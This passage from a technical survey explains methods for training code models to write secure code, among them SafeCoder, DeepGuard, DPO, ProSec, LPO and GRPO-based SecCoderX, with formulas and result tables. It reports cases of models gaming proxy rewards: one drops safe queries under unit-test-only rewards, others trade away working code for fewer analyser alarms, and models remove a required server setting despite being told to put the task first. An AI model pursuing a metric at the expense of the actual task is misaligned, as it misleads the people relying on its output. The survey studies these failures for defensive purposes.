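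The effect was large on some individual tasks. One task asked for JavaScript code that returns a requested file, much like the Node.js file server that Akhoundali and colleagues traced through tutorials and chatbots. StarCoder-1B never wrote a secure answer after ordinary tuning and always did after SafeCoder. The mined data contained only six JavaScript examples of path traversal, plus others in different languages. Training on so few examples seems more likely to have made the model favor a pattern it had already learned than to have taught it a new skill.

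The security figures are a weaker result than they look. They don't show how often the code is both secure and correct, because nobody ran the programs from those 60 tasks to check that they worked. CodeQL also helped choose the mined training pairs and then judged the output. If its rules miss one form of a flaw, SafeCoder gets no mined examples of that form and isn't penalized for writing it.

### DeepGuard: reading more of the model's layers

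A language model processes each token through a stack of layers and uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. In *DeepGuard*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) suspected that the last layer is poorly suited to detecting vulnerabilities. They trained a simple classifier on each layer of five code models to detect vulnerable code. In four of the models, the classifier's confidence peaked at an earlier layer and fell by the last. In Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, it fell from 0.89 to 0.33.

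DeepGuard combines the top four layers, using learned weights to favour the more informative ones. A small network, the security analyser, reads the result and scores each token between 0 and 1. The training data are 803 pairs adapted from SVEN's, with the same nine CWE types. Three losses apply:

- a contrastive loss, max(0, Δ − (s̄_sec − s̄_vul)), which falls to zero once the secure program's average score exceeds the vulnerable one's by a margin Δ;
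- the ordinary next-token loss on the secure program;
- a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities.

These losses train the analyser and a small set of added weights in the code model. During training, DeepGuard also keeps a tally for each token in the vocabulary, raising it when the token appears in secure programs and lowering it when the token appears in vulnerable ones. To steer the model during generation, DeepGuard adds these tallies to the model's raw token scores, with more weight if the analyser gives the prompt a low security score.

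Huang and colleagues measured joint scores on 18 tasks from CodeGuard+, using unit tests and CodeQL. They compared DeepGuard with SVEN and with CodeGuard+'s own decoding method, which constrains what the model can write and involves no training:

| Model | Original | SVEN | Constrained decoding | DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 69.59% | 70.47% | 71.18% | 80.76% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.88% | 61.12% | 70.29% | 73.35% |
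| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.00% | 61.00% | 76.47% | 68.82% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 68.76% | 68.06% | 75.82% | 70.35% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 61.76% | 74.24% | 63.82% | 80.71% |

DeepGuard beat the original model and SVEN every time. Its reported 11.9% improvement over SVEN is relative and equals an average gain of 7.8 percentage points. Constrained decoding, which requires no training, did better than DeepGuard on both DeepSeek models.

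The fine-tuned weights may account for little of DeepGuard's gain. When Huang and colleagues switched off the steering on Seed-Coder-8B, the joint score for secure, working code dropped from 80.71% to 61.47%, slightly below the original model's 61.76%. One possible reason the fine-tuned weights alone did not raise the score is that DeepGuard's next-token loss covers the whole secure program, so the few tokens that matter for security contribute little to it.

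Steering also lowers performance on ordinary tasks. Seed-Coder-8B originally solved 77.4% of HumanEval problems. It solved 79.6% with the fine-tuned weights alone and 72.1% with steering.

The evidence for combining layers is better, though incomplete. Using only the last layer reduced Seed-Coder-8B's joint score to 73.76%. But in the four models where the vulnerability signal faded in DeepGuard's diagnosis, it peaked below the top four layers, so DeepGuard does not use the layer where the signal was strongest.

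### Faults in the data

SafeCoder covers its 23 weakness types very unevenly. The mined data include 76 samples of cross-site scripting and only one of CWE-732, incorrect file permissions. On a separate set of tasks for weaknesses with no samples, Mistral 7B improved from 57.7% to 67.4% secure, but none of the other three models tested gained more than about a point, and one of them, StarCoder-1B, lost four. A developer can detect such gaps by listing the score for each weakness and language beside its number of training pairs, and by testing on weaknesses kept out of training.

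Many commits that look like security fixes don't fix a security flaw. He and Vechev found one that an existing dataset had labelled as a path traversal fix because its message contained the words "path" and "fix", but it only changed a directory name. Other commits fix a real flaw but also tidy up unrelated code. When He and Vechev trained SVEN on all 15,207 pairs from their source datasets, the code it generated was less secure and worked less often than when they trained it on the 803 pairs they had checked.

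In large collections, the labels on individual functions are often wrong. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026), in *Beyond the Diff*, cite manual audits that found the "vulnerable" label was correct for 25% of sampled functions in BigVul, 52% in CVEfixes and 60% in DiverseVul, compared with 94% in SVEN's data. Labels for whole commits can be more reliable, because a commit can fix a vulnerability even if some of the functions it changes were never vulnerable. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) estimates that labels are 92% accurate in one commit dataset and 79.8% accurate in another.

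SafeCoder's filter can make this error because CodeQL checks the whole project and SafeCoder then takes every function that the commit changed. The limit of 40 lines and two files reduces the risk.

Running the code is a stronger check of these labels. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild old versions of projects and try to trigger the reported flaws in 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable. The agents confirmed 57.2% of the labels and corrected 19.0%, leaving most of the rest undecided. For a dataset of SafeCoder's size, a developer could run an exploit test on both versions of a random sample of pairs and report how many pairs behave as labelled.

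Even for a correct pair, the unlikelihood loss may have no tokens to penalize. In the welcome page, the fix turns `name` into `escape(name)`, which only adds characters, so a character-by-character comparison marks nothing in the vulnerable version. SVEN avoids this by marking the whole changed line in the vulnerable version. But if the fix inserts a new line, such as a null-pointer check, the vulnerable version has no changed line to mark, so its mask is all zeros and L_vul is zero.

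Ouchebara and Dupont found that 32.6% of the vulnerable C/C++ functions in their dataset had fixes that only added code. The share was 39.6% for null-pointer errors and 42.3% for memory leaks. Counting the empty masks for each weakness before training would show how often the model will learn only from the secure version.

### Faults in what the model learns

A model can learn to associate a secure pattern with the wording of the training tasks. A developer can test for this by rewording the comments in a prompt without changing the task. When Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, informal rewording lowered security rates by about 9 points for SVEN and 2.7 for SafeCoder.

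Near-duplicates shared between the training and test sets can hide the same fault. When Ouchebara and Dupont's C/C++ data was split at random, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near-duplicate in the training set, usually their own fixed version. Keeping whole projects out of training and removing near-duplicates makes the test more informative. SafeCoder's 60 tasks are less prone to this problem because the team wrote or adapted them separately from the mined commits.

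Losing coding ability lowers both pass@1 on ordinary problems and the joint score. Mixing ordinary instructions into the training data does not always prevent this loss. In Huang and colleagues' tests, SafeCoder reduced Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's pass@1 from 91.00% to 63.94%, even as the model's security rate rose.

Using models to generate pairs could address the shortage. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) has a model write vulnerable code from a CWE description and then repair it. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to build repair pairs from real vulnerabilities.

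Extra pairs help less if they contain mistakes that the model would not have made. If the model already gives a vulnerable token a probability of 0.1, the unlikelihood loss starts at 0.105, which leaves little to correct. Computing L_vul for every pair before fine-tuning would identify these pairs with little compute. Sampling the vulnerable versions from the model itself avoids most of them, and several preference-optimisation methods do this.

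## Training on preferences between better and worse outputs

Preference optimisation trains a model on two answers to the same request, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. It uses a single loss based on the two answers' relative likelihood, whereas SafeCoder, which also trains on pairs, has separate losses for the secure and vulnerable programs. Developers usually apply preference optimisation after instruction tuning, so they can add it to a finished model without repeating the earlier training.

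### The DPO loss

Many of these methods build on direct preference optimisation (DPO). Before DPO, developers typically trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both steps with one loss. They started from the fact that the model with the best balance of reward and penalty satisfies

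r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The chance that someone prefers one answer to another is assumed to depend on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) cancels in that difference, which leaves a loss containing only the language models' probabilities:

L_DPO = −log σ(β [log (π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log (π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

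Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. The symbols are:

- x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one;
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer;
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage;
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1;
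- β controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. A smaller β allows larger changes.

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of a secure answer by 2 and lowers that of an insecure answer by 3. The log-ratios then differ by 2 − (−3) = 5, and multiplying by β gives 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss falls to 0.474. The pair's weight in the next update also falls, from 0.5 to 0.378, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

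The loss would also be 0.474 if the log-probability of the secure answer fell by 1 and that of the insecure answer fell by 6. The secure answer would be 37% as likely as before, and the lost probability would go to other answers, which might be broken or insecure in another way.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tracked small code models during DPO and found that the preferred answers became less likely, even when the models had first been fine-tuned on them. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same effect on test data and linked it to similarity between the two answers. This is a concern for security pairs, which are often nearly identical. However, *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that the number of edits between two answers predicts the effect poorly, and that similarity between the model's internal representations of the answers predicts it better.

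### ProSec: collecting the model's own mistakes

In *PROSEC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2025) collected mistakes from the model they were about to train, rather than using fixes mined from GitHub, which record programmers' mistakes.

They first needed requests that would provoke those mistakes, because only about 0.7% of the requests in an ordinary instruction dataset did. For each combination of programming language and CWE type, they asked a general model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which programming situations tend to produce the weakness. Claude then rewrote ordinary coding requests to fit those situations. A request about greeting users might become a request for a web page that displays a visitor's name. The rewritten request could not mention the weakness or ask for unsafe code.

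Xu and colleagues generated 10,000 requests for each weakness, grouped similar ones and kept 2,000 varied examples, at a cost of about $5. These requests produced 25 times as much vulnerable code as the ordinary dataset.

The target model then answered each request several times, and a static analyser flagged the vulnerable answers. The researchers returned each flagged answer to the same model with the analyser's findings and asked for a fix. They kept the fixes that passed the analyser. Each security pair has the rewritten request as its prompt, the fix as the preferred answer and the vulnerable original as the rejected one.

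Preferring any answer that the analyser didn't flag would have been easier, but such answers may avoid the problem instead of solving it. For example, a model asked for a program that lists the files in a folder may write a fixed command with an example folder name. The analyser doesn't flag the program because no user input reaches the command, but the model learns nothing about handling user input safely.

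### Pairs that protect ordinary coding

A model trained only on security pairs may start adding security measures everywhere, including where they cause errors. For example, code that puts a name in a web page should escape it, but escaping the name in a program that prints it to a terminal could change the characters on screen.

Xu and colleagues therefore added utility pairs, which train the model not to apply a security fix where it doesn't belong. The prompt in each pair is the ordinary request that Claude used to create the security request. The preferred answer is the model's normal response, and the rejected answer is the fix for the security request.

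To choose the most useful utility pairs, the team trained a trial copy of the model on the security pairs for 1,000 steps, saving it every 100. At each save, they measured the average log-probability per token of the normal answer to the ordinary request and of the fix to the security request. If the normal answer became steadily less likely as the fix became more likely, learning the fix was probably damaging that ordinary skill. They ranked the utility pairs by the strength of this relationship, kept the top two for each security pair, and then dropped the weakest fifth of those.

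The final training run mixes both kinds of pair and uses SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model:

L_SimPO = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should outscore the other. Dividing by length prevents an answer from scoring worse just because it is longer, which matters when a fix adds code. In a smaller test on Phi-3-mini, SimPO reduced the share of vulnerable code from 40.8% to 25.4%, while DPO reduced it to 34.7%. Part of that difference may come from tuning, since the team tuned only SimPO's settings extensively.

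### ProSec's results

The main comparison used two models that had already been through instruction tuning. Xu and colleagues trained each with SimPO, once on ProSec's data and once on SafeCoder's. They also tested a Code Llama that had SafeCoder's data in its instruction tuning. The security test was 694 tasks from CyberSecEval, and the two coding tests cover several languages:

| Model | Training | Vulnerable code | HumanEval pass@1 | MXEval pass@1 |
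|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 50.57% | 32.39% | 40.53% |
| Phi-3-mini | SafeCoder data | 44.72% | 28.93% | 41.79% |
| Phi-3-mini | ProSec data | 33.47% | 34.15% | 44.03% |
| Code Llama 7B | Original | 52.04% | 24.88% | 34.52% |
| Code Llama 7B | SafeCoder data | 40.33% | 27.76% | 35.33% |
| Code Llama 7B | ProSec data | 26.04% | 29.02% | 39.89% |
| Code Llama 7B | SafeCoder instruction tuning | 42.88% | 19.75% | 31.44% |

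ProSec reports that its models are 25.2% to 35.4% more secure, which is the relative reduction in vulnerable code compared with models trained on SafeCoder's data. The absolute reductions are 11.3 and 14.3 percentage points. For Code Llama, changing the data affected the vulnerability rate much more than changing the training stage. SafeCoder's data gave similar rates in instruction tuning and in SimPO, though the two runs started from different versions of the model.

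ProSec's average advantage over SafeCoder for Code Llama came from C, C++, Java and JavaScript. In Python, the model wrote vulnerable code 20.00% of the time with ProSec's data and 19.73% with SafeCoder's. ProSec also reduced vulnerable code in three other models, by 7.3 to 12.5 points.

These figures come from static analysis, and ProSec uses an analyser from the same line of work as the benchmark. The coding tests are separate from the security tasks, so the results don't show how often the answers to the security tasks worked.

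### Why a model's own mistakes may be better training data

Mined commits can include mistakes that the model already avoids. ProSec's rejected answers are programs that the model wrote itself, so each one contains a mistake that the model makes. The model also wrote the preferred answers, after it was given information about the flaw, so they are within its ability.

Both answers also share the model's naming and layout style, so the security fix should account for more of the difference between them. The clearest evidence of this benefit comes from outside code. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train six general models to resist harmful requests. Attacks succeeded least often when the model being trained had generated both answers in each pair and a reward model had ranked them. Some of the worst results came from pairing preferred answers from GPT-4o or another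 stronger model with rejected answers from the model being trained.

With GPT-4o's answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, but the model remained easy to attack. A simple classifier could also tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was learning superficial differences in style. This is a reason to be wary of pairing a model's insecure code with a stronger model's fix. It applies less directly to mined commits, where programmers wrote both versions.

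When Xu and colleagues cut ProSec's dataset to the size of SafeCoder's, the share of vulnerable code was 28.9%, compared with 33.1% for SafeCoder's data and 25.0% for the full ProSec set. This suggests that size explains about half of ProSec's advantage. The other half could come from using the model's own code or from better requests. Training one model on pairs collected from another would help separate these two explanations.

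### Localized Preference Optimization

In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) took the pairs for their dataset, DiSCo, from a stronger model. Their method, Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), changes the loss to concentrate on the security fix.

DiSCo was built using 10,000 GPT-4o prompts, which combined 534 descriptions of security problems with 75 Python libraries where such problems often occur. Each prompt asked for a vulnerable program, a minimally changed secure version, short explanations of both, and an instruction that could lead to either program without mentioning the security problem.

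CodeQL or Bandit still found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs. Sending the findings back to GPT-4o for one revision reduced that to 12.7%. Two more rounds reduced it to 9.4%, but GPT-4o began adding unnecessary layers of protection. The final dataset uses one revision and has 9,987 examples covering 431 CWE types.

Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to explain the security risk and then write the secure program. LPO then trains it to prefer the secure program to the vulnerable one when both follow the same explanation.

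### Why LPO restricts the loss

If two 100-line programs differ in only two lines, and each line has ten tokens, then 20 of the 1,000 tokens in each program account for the security difference. SimPO averages log-probabilities over all 1,000 tokens, so if training raises the log-probability of each of those 20 tokens in the secure program by 1, the average rises by only 0.02. With the β of 2 that Saqib and colleagues used, this adds 0.04 towards a margin of 0.5.

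The 980 shared tokens can also interfere. Those before the first changed line have the same context in both programs, so their contributions cancel. Later tokens follow different code, so their probabilities can differ slightly. Suppose the changes come early and each of 900 later tokens adds 0.03 to the gap in favour of the secure program. Together they add 27 before averaging, more than the 20 from the changed tokens. The model can therefore lower the loss by changing how it continues after an insecure line, without becoming less likely to write that line.

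LPO compares the two programs and marks the tokens that differ, much as SafeCoder does. With masks m⁺ for the secure program y⁺ and m⁻ for the insecure program y⁻, the loss is

Δ = (β/|y⁺|) ∑ₜ m⁺ₜ log P(y⁺ₜ | …) − (β/|y⁻|) ∑ₜ m⁻ₜ log P(y⁻ₜ | …)

L_LPO = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α ∑ₜ (1 − m⁺ₜ) log P(y⁺ₜ | …)

The first term of L_LPO applies the preference only to the differing tokens. The second is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the rest of the secure answer, weighted by α = 0.05 to preserve coding ability. Because Δ still divides by the full length of each program, the signal would remain weak without a larger β, so Saqib and colleagues set β to 10.

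### LPO's results

On SecurityEval, a set of 121 Python completion tasks, the share of valid programs with at least one alarm from CodeQL or Bandit was:

| Model | Original | SafeCoder | Fine-tuning on DiSCo | SimPO on DiSCo | LPO on DiSCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.0% | 50.9% | 29.3% | 28.8% | 20.9% |
| Code Llama 7B | 55.6% | 51.7% | 31.1% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6% | 50.3% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 14.7% |
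| StarCoder2 7B | 56.3% | 49.8% | 31.6% | 32.0% | 11.4% |

Fine-tuning on DiSCo greatly reduced the rate of insecure code, and SimPO barely reduced it further. LPO had the lowest rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and security benchmark. The exception was Phi-2 on a set of 29 prompts, where the rate was 64.3% after fine-tuning and 73.9% after LPO.

The masks appear to cause most of LPO's gain. One StarCoder2 run kept the masks and used the same β and γ as SimPO, but left out the term that preserves coding ability. Its rate of insecure programs was 8.0%, compared with 32.0% for SimPO. However, its pass@1 on HumanEvalX, a version of HumanEval, was 27.4%, compared with 38.3% for SimPO. Restoring the term raised pass@1 to 38.9% and the rate of insecure programs to 11.4%.

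The full method can still reduce coding ability. Mistral's HumanEvalX score fell from 37.1% after fine-tuning to 28.7% after LPO, close to the original model's 27.4%. On MBXP, another coding test, all four models scored lower after LPO than after fine-tuning, but higher than the original models.

StarCoder2 also scored better on security than its teacher, GPT-4o, which wrote insecure code 53.2% of the time even when instructed to keep security in mind. The comparison favours StarCoder2, because CodeQL and Bandit guided the revision of its training data and also scored its answers.

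### When to add a preference step

Yin and colleagues compared fine-tuning on secure answers with DPO on six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They made training pairs by inserting vulnerabilities into correct solutions to programming puzzles. On CyberSecEval, the original models wrote secure code 70.2–77.4% of the time. Fine-tuning alone raised this to 84.2–90.3%, but DPO alone reached only 71.9–80.9%. Running DPO after fine-tuning changed each model's score by less than a percentage point, with three improving and three getting worse.

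Together with the SimPO results on DiSCo, this suggests that standard preference optimisation on preference pairs built by others adds little to fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning is therefore the better first step when the model lacks the secure pattern. It is simpler and directly raises the probability of the secure answer.

Preference training makes more sense when the model can write secure code but seldom does. A developer can check this by giving the model some of its own flawed programs, with a description of each flaw, and asking it to repair them. If it repairs most of them without breaking them, it can supply its own preference pairs, as in ProSec, but there will be little to train on if it repairs few. When the pairs come from elsewhere, the LPO results support fine-tuning on them first and then applying the preference loss only to the tokens that differ.

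An alternative to training is to have the model repair its code at the time of use. Xu and colleagues let Phi-3-mini, without ProSec training, revise any answer that the analyser flagged. Allowing up to five revisions gave a vulnerability rate of 26.3%, close to ProSec's 25.0%, and allowing up to ten gave 19.4%. ProSec is faster at the time of use because the model needs no analyser or repeated answers.

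### Analyser errors in the labels

If an analyser misses a flaw, a vulnerable program can become the preferred answer. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, with human labels on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable programs, and 67% of its alarms were correct. Semgrep found 54% of them, and 52% of its alarms were correct.

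In that sample, about a third of the programs that CodeQL passed as secure were vulnerable. The error rate in ProSec's pairs may be lower, because each preferred answer deliberately repairs a flaw that the analyser can detect. When the analyser raises a false alarm, the model learns to prefer an unnecessary change.

Models can learn errors from their training pairs. GPT-4o often wrote passwords directly into the login code in DiSCo, and some of these examples remained after the revision. Models trained with LPO still made this mistake, and Saqib and colleagues attribute it to the data.

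Using the same analyser for training and testing can hide these errors. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, studied a related case where models received analyser alarms while writing code, without any training. On one benchmark, the guidance significantly increased the share of working programs with no alarms in all 12 comparisons. A separate judge, checked against human labels, found a significant security gain in only two. On another benchmark, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

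### Security gained by breaking the program

The other main failure is that a model becomes more secure by writing code that no longer works. ProSec reports this problem when the training data contain too few utility pairs. With only 10% of the available pairs, vulnerable code fell to 5.9%, but the score on ordinary coding tasks fell to 15.3%. With 70%, vulnerable code was at 25.6% and the coding score was 45.1%.

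Following an analyser too closely can also break a program. BaxBench requires the model to make its server reachable from outside its container, but Semgrep flags the setting that does this. When Lunghi and colleagues gave models this warning, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction to put the task first. The functional tests then failed, and the attacks could not reach the server either. A preference dataset built from the same warning would label the unreachable server as the better answer.

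Neither ProSec nor DiSCo runs functional tests on its pairs. ProSec checks the syntax, looks for signs of missing code and runs the analyser, so a fix that breaks the program can still become the preferred answer. General coding tests may not expose the damage. In the original paper, ProSec preserved Code Llama's HumanEval score, but Wu and colleagues re-tested the model and found that its ESR on security tasks had more than halved.

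A safer procedure is to run functional and exploit tests on both programs and keep the pair only if the preferred one passes every test. The developer can then track the joint score during training and stop if it falls, even if the number of alarms is still going down.

Good pairs also become less useful as training proceeds. ProSec collects its pairs once, from the original model, so they may later show mistakes the model no longer makes and miss new ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest generating and checking new answers throughout training.

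## Reinforcement learning with a reward for secure, working code

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and training makes the answers that score well more likely. The training examples therefore come from the current version of the model, unlike ProSec's pairs. The method requires a reward, which is any procedure that turns an answer into a number, such as running an analyser, using another model to grade the answer or attacking the program. It doesn't require example answers to copy.

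### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Several recent methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. For each prompt, the model writes G answers, and the reward procedure gives them scores r₁, …, r_G. The advantage of an answer is its distance from the group's average score, measured in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

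Training then maximises

J = (1/G) ∑ᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) ∑ₜ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β KL(π_θ, π_ref)

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρᵢₜ is the probability of token t in that answer under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every token in the answer, and a negative advantage pushes it down. The clip removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a fraction ε in one round. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, and β has the same role as in DPO.

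An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses the same clip but trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO replaces that network's prediction with the group's average reward.

Suppose the model writes ten answers to a prompt, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is secure and 0 otherwise. GRPO computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the mean of the ten rewards and dividing by their standard deviation. If only one answer is secure, its advantage is (1 − 0.1)/0.3 = 3, and each of the others gets −0.33. If five are secure, they get 1 and the others get −1. If all ten get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about security from the prompt. GRPO therefore works only on prompts that the model sometimes answers securely and sometimes doesn't, and it suits models that can write secure code but rarely do.

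Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers succeed or nearly all fail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a proposal to drop the division for this reason. Dropping it would also weaken the signal from rare successes. In the example above, the single secure answer would have an advantage of 0.9 instead of 3.

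### What the model learns depends on the reward

The algorithm has no information about security except the reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, trained the same models with different rewards. Their method, REAL, uses PPO and combines the share of unit tests that a program passes with a score of 1 or 0 from a static analyser. Code that doesn't run scores −1. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on SafeSQL, a set of 85 database tasks that invite SQL injection:

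| Reward in training | Works | No alarm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Unit tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Analyser only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

With unit tests as the only reward, the model got better at writing working queries but almost stopped writing safe ones. Pasting the user's input straight into the query passes an ordinary test, so the reward didn't discourage it. On SecCodePLT+, a broader set of 164 tasks, each reward used alone gave a joint score of 28.7%, compared with 61.6% for the combined reward and 11.0% for the original model.

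The same analyser supplied the reward and scored these results, so the table is good evidence that the model learns what the reward measures, but weaker evidence that the final code resists attack.

### Analysers, learned detectors and executed attacks

The static analyser that Yao and colleagues wrote covers 18 CWE types, mostly by tracing user input to dangerous functions. A narrow analyser can make the security part of the reward useless. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gave 60% of its reward for passing tests and 40% for avoiding Bandit alarms, but Bandit raised no alarms in its pilot evaluation, so the security score was always 1.0 and didn't distinguish between answers. Many analysers also need code that compiles, while a coding request may ask for a single function that doesn't compile on its own.

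Learned detectors can score incomplete code. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, trained a model that scores a program piece by piece as another model writes it, splitting the code mainly at blank lines. For training, they compared vulnerable functions with their fixed versions and labelled the pieces that the fix changed as vulnerable. The score rᵢ for each piece is the predicted probability that it is secure minus the probability that it is vulnerable. The overall score gives more weight to risky pieces:

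R = ∑ᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/τ) / ∑ⱼ exp(−rⱼ/τ)

If nine pieces score 0.9 and one scores −0.8, the plain average is 0.73, which would hide the problem. With τ = 1, however, the weighted score is 0.26.

Running attacks against the generated code can detect any weakness that has a visible effect at runtime. This requires code that runs and an input that triggers the flaw, and finding that input is the hard part.

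Speed matters because a training step may involve thousands of programs. Wu and colleagues found common analysers slower and less accurate than their own learned detector on comparable hardware. CodeQL, for instance, may have to run several rules on each program. Testing programs with attacks also requires writing the attacks and running the code, although a developer can write the attacks once and reuse them.

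The three approaches also differ in how often they are wrong. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, compared several judges on programs that three GPT models had written for CWEval, whose expert-written tests supplied the correct verdicts. Some judges saw the source code. Others saw a trace, which is a record of what the program did under attack:

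| Judge | Evidence | Vulnerable cases caught | Secure cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | Source code | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Source code | 72.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Trace | 99.8% | 23.9% |
| Fixed rules | Trace | 97.4% | 2.3% |

CodeQL's detection rate is almost the same as the 34% that Firouzi and Ghafari measured on different programs. GPT-5.2 judged source code correctly 61% of the time and traces 88% of the time, probably because a trace records a single execution, while source code allows many. The traces came from CWEval's own attacks, so the figures measure how well each judge recognises a successful attack, not how often an automated system would find one.

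### SecCoderX's prompts and reward model

In February 2026, Wu and colleagues published SecCoderX, which uses GRPO with a learned detector. They built both the training prompts and the detector's training data from collections of known vulnerabilities. These collections contain flawed code but no requests that might lead someone to write it, so the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent them.

For each vulnerable function, Gemini listed five or ten software projects in which similar code might appear. It then wrote a coding request for a project in a randomly chosen programming language, designed to elicit code with the same weakness without mentioning it. In one example, the original C function reads a default-directory setting and can follow a link to the wrong file. Gemini listed a build system that stores files at a path the user chooses, a deployment tool and a music program that loads plug-ins.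 The requests were for code in Python, Java and JavaScript.

The full set has about 24,000 prompts covering 24 CWE types and five languages. Some prompts reveal more about the security requirement than intended. The build-system request, for example, includes an instruction to reject paths that lead outside the workspace, so it tests whether the model can follow a security instruction rather than whether it considers security unprompted.

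The detector is Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 37,000 labelled programs with explanations written by GPT-4.1, then trained it with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. When the detector scores an answer, its prompt includes the CWE type that the coding request was designed to provoke. Averaged over four test sets, this hint raised precision (the share of alarms that are correct) from 54.0% to 59.4% and recall (the share of vulnerable programs caught) from 78.8% to 81.2%.

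These averages imply a noisy reward. If half the test programs were vulnerable, the detector flagged roughly 55% of the secure programs and 81% of the vulnerable ones. Secure answers would still score better on average, but by much less than with a perfect detector.

Rewarding only the verdict also leaves the explanation unchecked. In an example that Wu and colleagues present as a success, the detector correctly labels a C++ function as vulnerable. Its explanation is that the function writes to memory before checking the index, but the printed code checks it first.

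### Working through the reward formula

Writing unit tests for 24,000 prompts would have cost too much. Wu and colleagues instead had the original model answer each prompt once, and then rewarded new answers for resembling that reference. The reward has four parts:

- r_fmt is 1 if the answer puts its code in a marked code block and 0 otherwise.
- r_vul is 2 if the detector finds the code secure and 0 otherwise.
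- r_len compares the number of lines with the reference. It is 1 for anything from 30% shorter to 50% longer, −0.5 for code between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 beyond those limits.
- r_ast, between 0 and 1, is the similarity of the two programs' syntax trees, which show how statements and expressions nest. The comparison ignores the names of variables and functions.

The total is

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_ast)

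The last term is large only when an answer is secure and has a reasonable length. It vanishes for insecure code and turns negative for code that is secure but too short or too long. Four cases show the effect:

| Answer | r_fmt | r_vul | r_len | r_ast | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, similar length | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6 |
| Insecure, similar length | 1 | 0 | 1 | any | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
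| Empty code block | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3 |
| Secure, 60% longer | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0.8 | 1 + 2 − 2 − 7.2 = −6.2 |

If the first three answers formed a group, their rewards would have a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 4.33. The advantages would be (7.6 − 2.2)/4.33 = 1.25 for the secure answer, −0.05 for the insecure one and −1.20 for the empty one. GRPO would strongly reinforce the secure answer, strongly discourage the empty one and have little effect on the insecure one.

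With the advantage formula, a model can't learn security from a group that contains no secure answer. SecCoderX uses groups of ten answers. If nine were insecure and one was empty, each insecure answer would have an advantage of 0.33, and training would make the insecure answers more likely.

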